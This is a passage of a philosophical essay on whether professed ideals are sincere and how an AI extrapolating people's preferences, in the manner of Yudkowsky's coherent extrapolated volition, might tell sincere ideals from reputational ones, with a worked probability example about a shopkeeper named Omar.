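
### Three ways an ideal can be valuable

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, partly because "worth keeping" can mean three things. Generosity may be useful as a public standard, because people are better off if everyone praises it and expects it of others. It may be a correct standard, meaning that people ought to be generous whatever anyone thinks. Or Anna may want it for her own life.

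An ideal can be valuable in one of these ways and not the others. The custom of praising the host's cooking makes dinners more pleasant, but guests have no duty to enjoy the food. Perhaps we ought to give away everything we don't need, but as a public standard this could fail badly, because most people would ignore it or lie about following it. And a man may very much want to be someone who never asks for help, even though this would be no use to anyone and he would be wrong to admire it.

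Most of the defences of hypocrisy support the first kind of value. If Elster is right that speakers can't give selfish reasons in public, the ideal of the common good is useful in a debate even if everyone in the room is selfish. Kant's courtesies make company more pleasant and encourage others to be courteous. The case for condemning hypocrites supports the same kind of value, since condemnation is meant to let listeners rely on what people profess. Shklar only warns against certain cures for hypocrisy, so her argument doesn't show that an ideal has even this kind of value.

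They offer less support for the second. La Rochefoucauld's pretender shows us what people around her admire, and if many different societies admire honesty, that is some evidence that honesty is right. But people often admire what they see others admiring. Elster says he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, because unanimity may come from conformity rather than good reasons. An ideal that everyone professes may also owe its support to conformity. Kant doesn't infer what is moral from what people pretend to be, since he thinks we must know what morality requires before we can tell which manners to encourage. And Schaefer and Jeffers's norm works equally well for good and bad standards, because it penalizes any mismatch.

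None of these arguments shows that Anna now wants to be generous. The closest is the prediction, in Kant and in the theory that Elster examines, that people who pretend for long enough will come to mean it. Even if that is true of Anna, we can't conclude that she wants to change in this way. Cynical friends might one day make her sincerely want to be hard-headed, but we wouldn't say that she already wants that today.

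If we still think Anna ought to give more, we can say so and try to persuade her that generosity is right or that other people need her help. She can then disagree, but she loses that chance if someone presents the conclusion as her own deepest wish. A government can tax her to pay for a hospital without claiming that she secretly wants to be generous.

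## Extrapolating a person whose ideals are mixed

Unlike a government taxing Anna, an AI acting for the person she wishes she were would have to decide what she really wants. Most people are harder cases than Anna, because they partly mean their ideals and partly benefit from them. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai invented an agent with such mixed ideals to test proposals for extrapolating human preferences.

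### An agent in two parts

The agent has an unconscious part (the "master") that wants only health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part (the "slave") that controls everything the agent says and does. The master can reward and punish the slave with pleasure and pain, and it can change which things the slave wants for their own sake. The slave normally has no idea what the master is doing.

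Suppose the agent is a number theorist called Nadia, whose unconscious part has made her obsessed with number theory as a way to win status. Nadia says she loves mathematics for its own sake, and the part of her that is speaking really does. One day she comes to think that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that she should go into politics and philanthropy, because her unconscious part has found that they are a better route to status and power. She now says, honestly, that she wants power only to help people. Once her power is secure, her unconscious part has no more use for her altruism, and she loses interest in helping people.

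On any given day Nadia's ideals are sincere, because she would do mathematics even if nobody would ever know. Yet over her lifetime she holds only the ideals that bring her status. Wei Dai considers three ways to extrapolate someone like her, which would treat her ideals roughly as follows:

| Whose preferences count | Her love of mathematics | Her altruism |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent's | Drop it if something else brings more status | Drop it once she has power |
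| The conscious part's | Keep it if the AI asks before her change of heart | Keep it only if the AI asks while she is seeking power |
| A compromise | Some mathematics, some status | Some help for others, some power |

The case for extrapolating the whole agent is that every mind contains subroutines with their own functions, and we don't usually treat those functions as what the person wants. Part of Nadia's brain keeps her upright, but nobody would call standing one of her ideals. If her love of mathematics is like that, an AI that could make her famous should do so and disregard the mathematics, even though she would be horrified, because on this view her horror is also just a subroutine.

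Counting only the conscious part avoids that result. Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the conscious part also runs the agent from day to day. It could even win, since an altruistic Nadia might program an altruistic AI and switch it on before her unconscious part could delete the altruism. Wei Dai objects that the outcome depends on when the AI examines the person. A commenter replied that chance often decides what we want, as when we fall in love, and that this doesn't make us want it less. This is a good point about how a desire begins, but the AI can't follow both Nadia at 35 and Nadia at 50, who would give it opposite instructions.

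Robin Hanson regards our conscious ideals as largely public relations. Wei Dai thinks a compromise between the conscious and unconscious parts of a person best represents Hanson's position, but says he isn't sure he understands the rationale for it. A compromise also has a practical problem, because the unconscious part can influence what the conscious part wants. If the AI promised half its help to whatever the conscious part wanted, the unconscious part could make Nadia consciously want status and so get both halves. Another commenter would give the unconscious part's goals exactly as much weight as the conscious part wants them to have. The AI then wouldn't have to decide how to weigh the two parts' goals against each other, but the unconscious part could manipulate that weight in the same way.

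The model may overstate how strategic the unconscious part is. One critic pointed out that too few people gain status from mathematics for status to explain why so many talented people devote themselves to it. He thought it more likely that humans generally tend to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages, because every society needs people to develop difficult skills, such as hunting whales or digging. If he is right, Nadia has no hidden strategic goals that could be her true ones. Social encouragement gave her a love of mathematics, much as it gave Ruth her generosity, and most of the case for extrapolating the whole agent disappears.

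### Talking, acting and approving

The model also leaves out weakness of will, since Nadia always does what her conscious part decides. The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, tried to fix this by having the unconscious part control actions and the conscious part control speech. Most people lie badly, so it helps if the conscious part sincerely believes in admirable goals. But someone who never acted on those goals would convince nobody, and eventually the conscious part would notice too, so the unconscious part sometimes acts on them. Alexander once crossed the street to avoid a beggar. In his model, this let him keep both his money and his belief that he was compassionate.

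Some readers didn't recognize themselves in this. One said that she had a single mind and was aware of some of what it did. Another thought consciousness had many uses, such as concentrating on a book, and compared it to a business park in which the public relations department is only one tenant. Alexander answered that the theories make different predictions. If consciousness exists for reflection, the reasons people give for their decisions should be the real ones, while on his account they should often be excuses people think of afterwards. The second reader replied that he had never denied that the brain has a public relations department. So they disagree mostly about how big that department is, and the evidence on self-deception doesn't settle that.

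Another comment in the same discussion shows why even decent people may profess too much. Suppose everyone claims to be three points more generous, on some scale, than they act, and everyone knows it. Listeners will then subtract three, so a man who acts like a five and says "five" will seem like a two. He had better say "eight". If an AI took the gap between his words and his conduct as a sign of bad character, it would be penalizing him for following a convention his listeners already understand.

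Alexander also draws a distinction that helps define an ideal. *Liking* something is enjoying it, *wanting* it is being motivated to get it, and *approving* of it is feeling that it fits the person you mean to be. A heroin addict likes and wants heroin but may not approve of taking it. Many people like reading serious non-fiction and approve of it, but can rarely bring themselves to start. Someone may approve of working in a soup kitchen without wanting to go or enjoying it, although one reader objected that volunteers often enjoy it more than they expected.

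Approval easily controls actions that require no effort, such as telling your friends that you are going to learn Swahili, but difficult ones, such as learning it, need a stronger motive. Alexander noticed that if very powerful machines acted on preferences people typed in, they would follow what people approve of over what they want or like, because typing is easy.

The phrase "more the people we wished we were" gives approval the same advantage, which may be just what the addict needs. But if Steven Byrnes is right that we tend to endorse whichever of our desires our friends admire, approval is also what other people's opinions influence most. The reluctant soup-kitchen volunteer would approve of volunteering whether she has a sincere ideal and a weak will or has only absorbed her friends' opinion of soup kitchens.

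### What better self-knowledge would remove

A commenter asked Wei Dai what the conscious part of a person would want if it learned about the unconscious part. He replied that he didn't know, and that this was one of the questions he was asking. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would have to answer that question for everybody, because it would work out what people would want if they knew more, including about themselves.

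The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes. He believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart, but if he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

This safeguard works well against ideals that depend on a mistake about one's own motives. Someone who believes she loves generosity, but learns from the printout that she loves only applause, may well drop the ideal. Ruth would read her printout, feel embarrassed about the good seats at the dinner, and still want to give. Anna would learn nothing from hers, because she already knows she is pretending, but the AI would learn that too and could disregard the ideal she professes.

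Nadia is the difficult case. If she learns while she is still an altruist that her altruism will vanish when she gets power, she may ask the AI to protect it from her unconscious part, just as Fred would ask for help with his hatred. If she learns this ten years later, she may be glad her altruism is gone. Self-knowledge removes her illusions, but she has no false belief about altruism itself that it could correct.

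Arbital pairs self-knowledge with greater self-control, and notes that this raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". The order of the two matters because, if the AI strengthened Anna's self-control first, the part of her that makes speeches about generosity would gain control of the rest of her before anyone had examined it.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about order with the made-up word "flongy". You can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would need the definition to ask. But you can ask what you would mean by "wisdom" if you knew more and thought faster, and then put the same question to the slightly wiser person who answers. Similarly, to find out whether Anna wants to be generous, an AI should ask a version of her who is better informed but otherwise unchanged, rather than one who is more generous.

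### Safeguards that could entrench a display

Yudkowsky would also have the AI count only the desires a person wants counted. It would ask "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before asking what Fred's extrapolated self wants. This is how Fred gets rid of his hatred. But if a wish to seem good shapes the ideals people profess, it may also shape which desires they say should count.

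A man might have two equally strong desires, to help his neighbours and to be richer than they are, but never have admitted the envy to himself. When the AI asks which desires to include, he names only the kindness, so the envy gets no weight even though it is just as strong. This helps him if he really wants to be rid of his envy. But if he only wants to be the kind of man who would say so, the AI has made another flattering statement binding. The same question could instead remove an ideal he professes for the sake of his reputation, provided that he has read his printout first and is willing to admit that he only says it to impress people.

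Yudkowsky's caution about distant extrapolations gives some protection. He measures distance by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. At a short distance, she would agree immediately. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. He notes that the wish to be a better person may add a lot of distance, and that distance should weaken reasons to do something much faster than reasons not to do something. If our remote descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

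So if the AI strengthened Anna's generosity, asked the more generous Anna what she wanted to be next, and repeated this several times, the saintly Anna at the end couldn't easily give away the real Anna's savings. But she might still be able to veto the real Anna's choices. If she predicted that the real Anna would one day be ashamed of buying a boat, the AI might stop the purchase, and the real Anna would go without the boat because of an ideal she professed for effect.

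A more serious flaw in the measure of distance is that people readily agree with compliments. A self-deceived person will agree at once that deep down she wishes to be more generous, which makes this a short-distance extrapolation, but she will need a great deal of persuading that she would rather keep her money and be admired. An AI that trusted short distances would favour the ideal she displays over what she really wants. To avoid this, it would have to correct her beliefs about herself before measuring how readily she agrees.

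Yudkowsky also wants to give less weight to muddled wishes, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. This would discount the ideals of people who resent every sacrifice they make for them, but unfortunately also the ideals of weak-willed people who mean what they say.

An AI built to Yudkowsky's design might not be this cautious. While revising the essay, he decided that the rules about distance and agreement might not belong in the AI's starting instructions, because they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

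### When everybody professes the same thing

The AI is meant to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky expects kindness to do well under this rule, because the wishes of people who love everyone add up, while two nations that hate each other want opposite things and their wishes cancel out. The rule protects people from each other's eccentric wishes but not from a shared pretence, because ideals that people profess for approval also add up. Audiences nearly everywhere reward talk of honesty and generosity, so if a billion people were like Anna, the AI would find a billion matching statements.

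Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher, argues that such agreement can have no content. In her account of preference falsification, people say what they feel threatened into saying, and sometimes hide the threat from themselves. If everyone says they want the common good, and "the common good" means a rough average of what everyone says they want, then the phrase mostly refers to itself.

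A little algebra shows when this happens. Let $s_i$ be how much person $i$ would value some outcome for her own reasons, and let $G$ be how good it is for everyone, which we define as the average of what people say. If each person says that she gives weight $a$ to the common good and the rest to her own reasons, her stated value is

$$U_i = a\,G + (1-a)\,s_i .$$

Averaging over everyone gives $G = aG + (1-a)\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average of people's own reasons. If $a$ is less than 1, this simplifies to $G = \bar{s}$, so the common good is the average of what people want for themselves. If $a$ equals 1, the equation reduces to $G = G$, which is true for any $G$. Eight friends choosing a restaurant have this problem when each insists on going wherever the others would like.

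The person's own reasons in this example needn't be selfish, but Taylor thinks that everyone has some selfish reasons, and that purely altruistic preferences usually come from subtracting the selfish preferences. If so, an AI needs information about the unflattering desires that people would be most inclined to leave out.

Taylor also thinks that falsification is very common, but her evidence for this is weaker. She points out that people's stated values differ greatly between historical periods, that adults' values depend more on their culture than children's do, and that people often say they want things they have no motivation to pursue. But the first two patterns could also arise because societies and children learn, and weakness of will explains much of the third. A reader asked whether one falsified preference would make all the others suspect, even unrelated ones, so that we should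 doubt that someone who lies about politics really likes chocolate. Taylor answered that it might not affect every value but would affect quite a lot, especially related ones.

Arbital describes a check that could expose Nadia, though it is meant to deal with people who would happily own and mistreat artificial minds. The AI first extrapolates everybody. It then extrapolates only the project's contributors and gives them a single yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everybody again but leaves out whatever in each person would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

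Unchecked power is a stricter test than an anonymous laboratory experiment, because someone who has it no longer needs anyone's good opinion. Nadia's altruism would fail this test, but the test covers only how people treat others, so it wouldn't expose someone who only pretends to love mathematics. It is also a drastic remedy, since the part of Nadia that doesn't care about others would lose its influence on everything else as well.

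### A worked case

None of these safeguards determines how sure an AI should be before it strengthens an ideal. Suppose Omar, who owns a hardware shop, says he wants to be honest and generous. Before looking at his record, we think each ideal is as likely to be sincere as reputational, so the odds are 1:1. The figures that follow are invented.

We can update the odds using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere person would behave as Omar did, divided by the probability that a person with a reputational ideal would.

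Omar tells a supplier about an undercharge that nobody else would have noticed. If 60% of sincere people would do this and 20% of others would, the likelihood ratio is 3. He also signs a contract to forfeit $200 if an auditor finds that he has misled a customer. His business partner knows about the contract, so a pretender might sign too, which makes signing weaker evidence than if he had done it in secret. If 10% of sincere people would sign and 5% of others would, the likelihood ratio is 2.

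His record on generosity is different. He gives at the business association's charity evenings but gives nothing when there is no list of donors. If 20% of sincere people and 80% of the others would behave like this, the ratio is 1/4. He also declines to read a free leaflet on what happens to families the charity can't afford to help. If 30% of sincere people and 60% of the others would avoid it, the ratio is 1/2.

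| | Honesty | Generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| After seeing what he does unobserved | 3:1 | 1:4 |
| After the contract or the leaflet | 6:1 | 1:8 |
| Probability that the ideal is sincere | 6/7, or 86% | 1/9, or 11% |

Whether to act on these probabilities depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it is three times as bad to strengthen an ideal that Omar doesn't want to live by as it is to discard one that he does. That seems a reasonable starting point, because a man who has lost some help with his ideal can still ask for it, whereas a man whom the AI has changed may no longer want to complain. If $p$ is the probability that the ideal is sincere, the expected harm is $3(1-p)$ from strengthening it and $p$ from discarding it. The AI should strengthen it only if

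$$3(1-p) < p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

So the AI should strengthen Omar's honesty and leave his generosity alone. The expected harm is 0.43 if it strengthens his honesty and 0.86 if it leaves his honesty alone. For generosity, the figures are 2.67 and 0.11.

The result for honesty is sensitive to our assumptions. If we had started with odds of 1:3 because we thought most professed honesty was for show, we would have ended at 2:1, or 67%. If wrongly strengthening an ideal were nine times as bad as wrongly discarding one, the threshold would be 90%. The result for generosity would hold under both changes.

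### Counting the same evidence twice

We multiplied the ratios as though the pieces of evidence were independent, but they may not be. Perhaps some pretenders suspect that somebody is always checking, and so they both report the undercharge and sign the contract.

Out of 100 sincere people, 60 report the undercharge, and 10% of those, or 6, also sign. Out of 100 pretenders, 20 report it and 5 sign. If signing had nothing to do with reporting, 5% of the 20 pretenders who report, or 1 person, would also sign, and the odds would be 6:1. But if all 5 pretenders who sign are among the 20 suspicious ones who report, then 6 sincere people and 5 pretenders do both, and the odds are 6:5. The probability that Omar is sincere falls from 86% to 55%, although each test on its own is as good as before.

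To avoid this, we should consider only people who have already reported the undercharge, and ask how much more likely the sincere ones are to sign than the pretenders. It also helps if a pretender would need a different reason to pass each test. Repeating a test with another anonymous payment would add little evidence, but asking someone to give up unearned credit might add more.

The two findings about Omar's generosity could also share a cause, such as a bad year in the shop that made him avoid everything to do with charity. If the leaflet adds no evidence, the odds stay at 1:4, a probability of 20%, which is far below the threshold. Such a cause might also make the drop in his giving weaker evidence than we thought.

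The AI can also wait before choosing. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave a question open and call a programmer when people's wishes are too chaotic to predict. Suppose that waiting for more evidence about Omar does 0.5 units of harm, on the scale where discarding a sincere ideal does 1. Then the AI should strengthen an ideal only above about 83%, discard it below 50%, and wait in between. Omar's honesty just passes the 83% threshold if the evidence is independent, but at 55% the AI should wait.

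### Weak ideals and misleading conduct

There is an 11% chance that Omar wants to be generous, so if the AI discarded that ideal for 100 people like him, it would be discarding a sincere ideal for about 11 of them. Many of those 11 might be like the people who approve of reading non-fiction but never pick up the book.

We could also have misjudged the ratio. Suppose that when there is no donor list, only 10% of strong-willed sincere people give nothing, but 80% of weak-willed ones do, because nobody has reminded them. If half of all sincere people are weak-willed, then 45% of them would behave like Omar, compared with 80% of pretenders. The ratio is then about 0.56 instead of 0.25, and the probability that he is sincere doubles to about 22%. A better test would be to send him a reminder that nobody else knows about. If he gives, he may have needed a reminder rather than an audience.

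It is tempting to avoid all this by ignoring what people say and treating their conduct as their true self. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and so do many AI systems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why this can't tell us what people value unless we also know what mistakes they make. In a common model, the probability that someone makes choice $c$ is

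$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how much she can expect to value the result and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses what she values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random.

Suppose Omar keeps his money nine times out of ten when he could give it away unobserved. By this formula, $\beta$ times the strength of his preference for keeping it must equal $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. He may be fairly reliable ($\beta = 1$) and prefer keeping it by 2.2, or half as reliable ($\beta = 0.5$) and prefer keeping it by 4.4. He may also prefer *giving* by 2.2 and systematically do the opposite of what he values ($\beta = -1$). All three explanations fit his behaviour equally well.

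Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the possibility that people always act against their own values. We rule it out because of what we already believe about human beings, and we need the same kind of background belief to decide whether Omar is stingy or weak-willed. Someone who says his bank statement shows the real Omar has already assumed that he is stingy.

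Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not base an AI's goals on preferences at all. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant could help Omar set up a monthly donation when he asked, without deciding whether he wished to be generous. People would still profess ideals while negotiating the standards, but a standard can be useful to everyone even if few of its supporters want to live by it.

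### Whether AI systems learn what people profess or what they do

An AI that learned about people largely from their writing might mistake the ideals they profess for how they behave. The most direct evidence on this is *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compares 47 people with ten language models, using a questionnaire about values and a set of scenarios that required choosing what to do. Across ten kinds of value, the models' average answers correlated with the people's at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the scenarios. But for both people and models, the values reported on the questionnaire were only weakly related to the values expressed in the scenario choices.

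These models seem to have learned both the values people profess and the choices people say they would make, and to give whichever the question calls for. If we asked one what people value, we would probably get the professed version. The study can't show whether the models have learned how people behave when nobody is looking, because choosing an answer to a scenario is still telling a researcher what you would do. The averages also hide that the people varied a good deal from one another while the models hardly did.

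A model's choices may not be stable enough to call practice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) reports that four widely used models often departed from their stated principles in concrete situations, and that a small change in the format of the question could reverse the choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a similar finding, that whether models seem to have consistent values depends strongly on how researchers ask. We might suspect a person whose answers change with the wording of trying to please, but a model may have had no settled preference to report.

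### Ideals that only a few people can follow

An ideal can be sincere and still be unsafe to strengthen in everybody. Imagine a village of 100 adults that admires its monks, who pray all day, grow no food and have no children. Each farmer grows enough to feed 1.1 people, so the village needs at least 91 farmers and can support at most nine monks. The farmers sincerely wish they were more like the monks, and an AI that considered them one at a time would find nothing wrong with granting the wish. But a tenth monk would leave the village short of food, and if all the farmers became monks, there would be no next generation.

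Soldiers who run towards danger are another example. A community may survive because some of its members do this, but not if everyone does, since some people have to stay behind and produce food. The community therefore has good reason to honour such soldiers, and its other members have good reason to praise an ideal that they don't live by.

Each farmer would pass a test of his sincerity, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem. The AI would have to show him what the village would be like if everyone got the same wish, and then ask again. He would probably find that he wants there to be monks and wants to honour them, but would like to go on farming himself. Honesty is different, because people can rely on each other more as more of them practise it. An AI could make all 100 villagers more honest without reducing the harvest.
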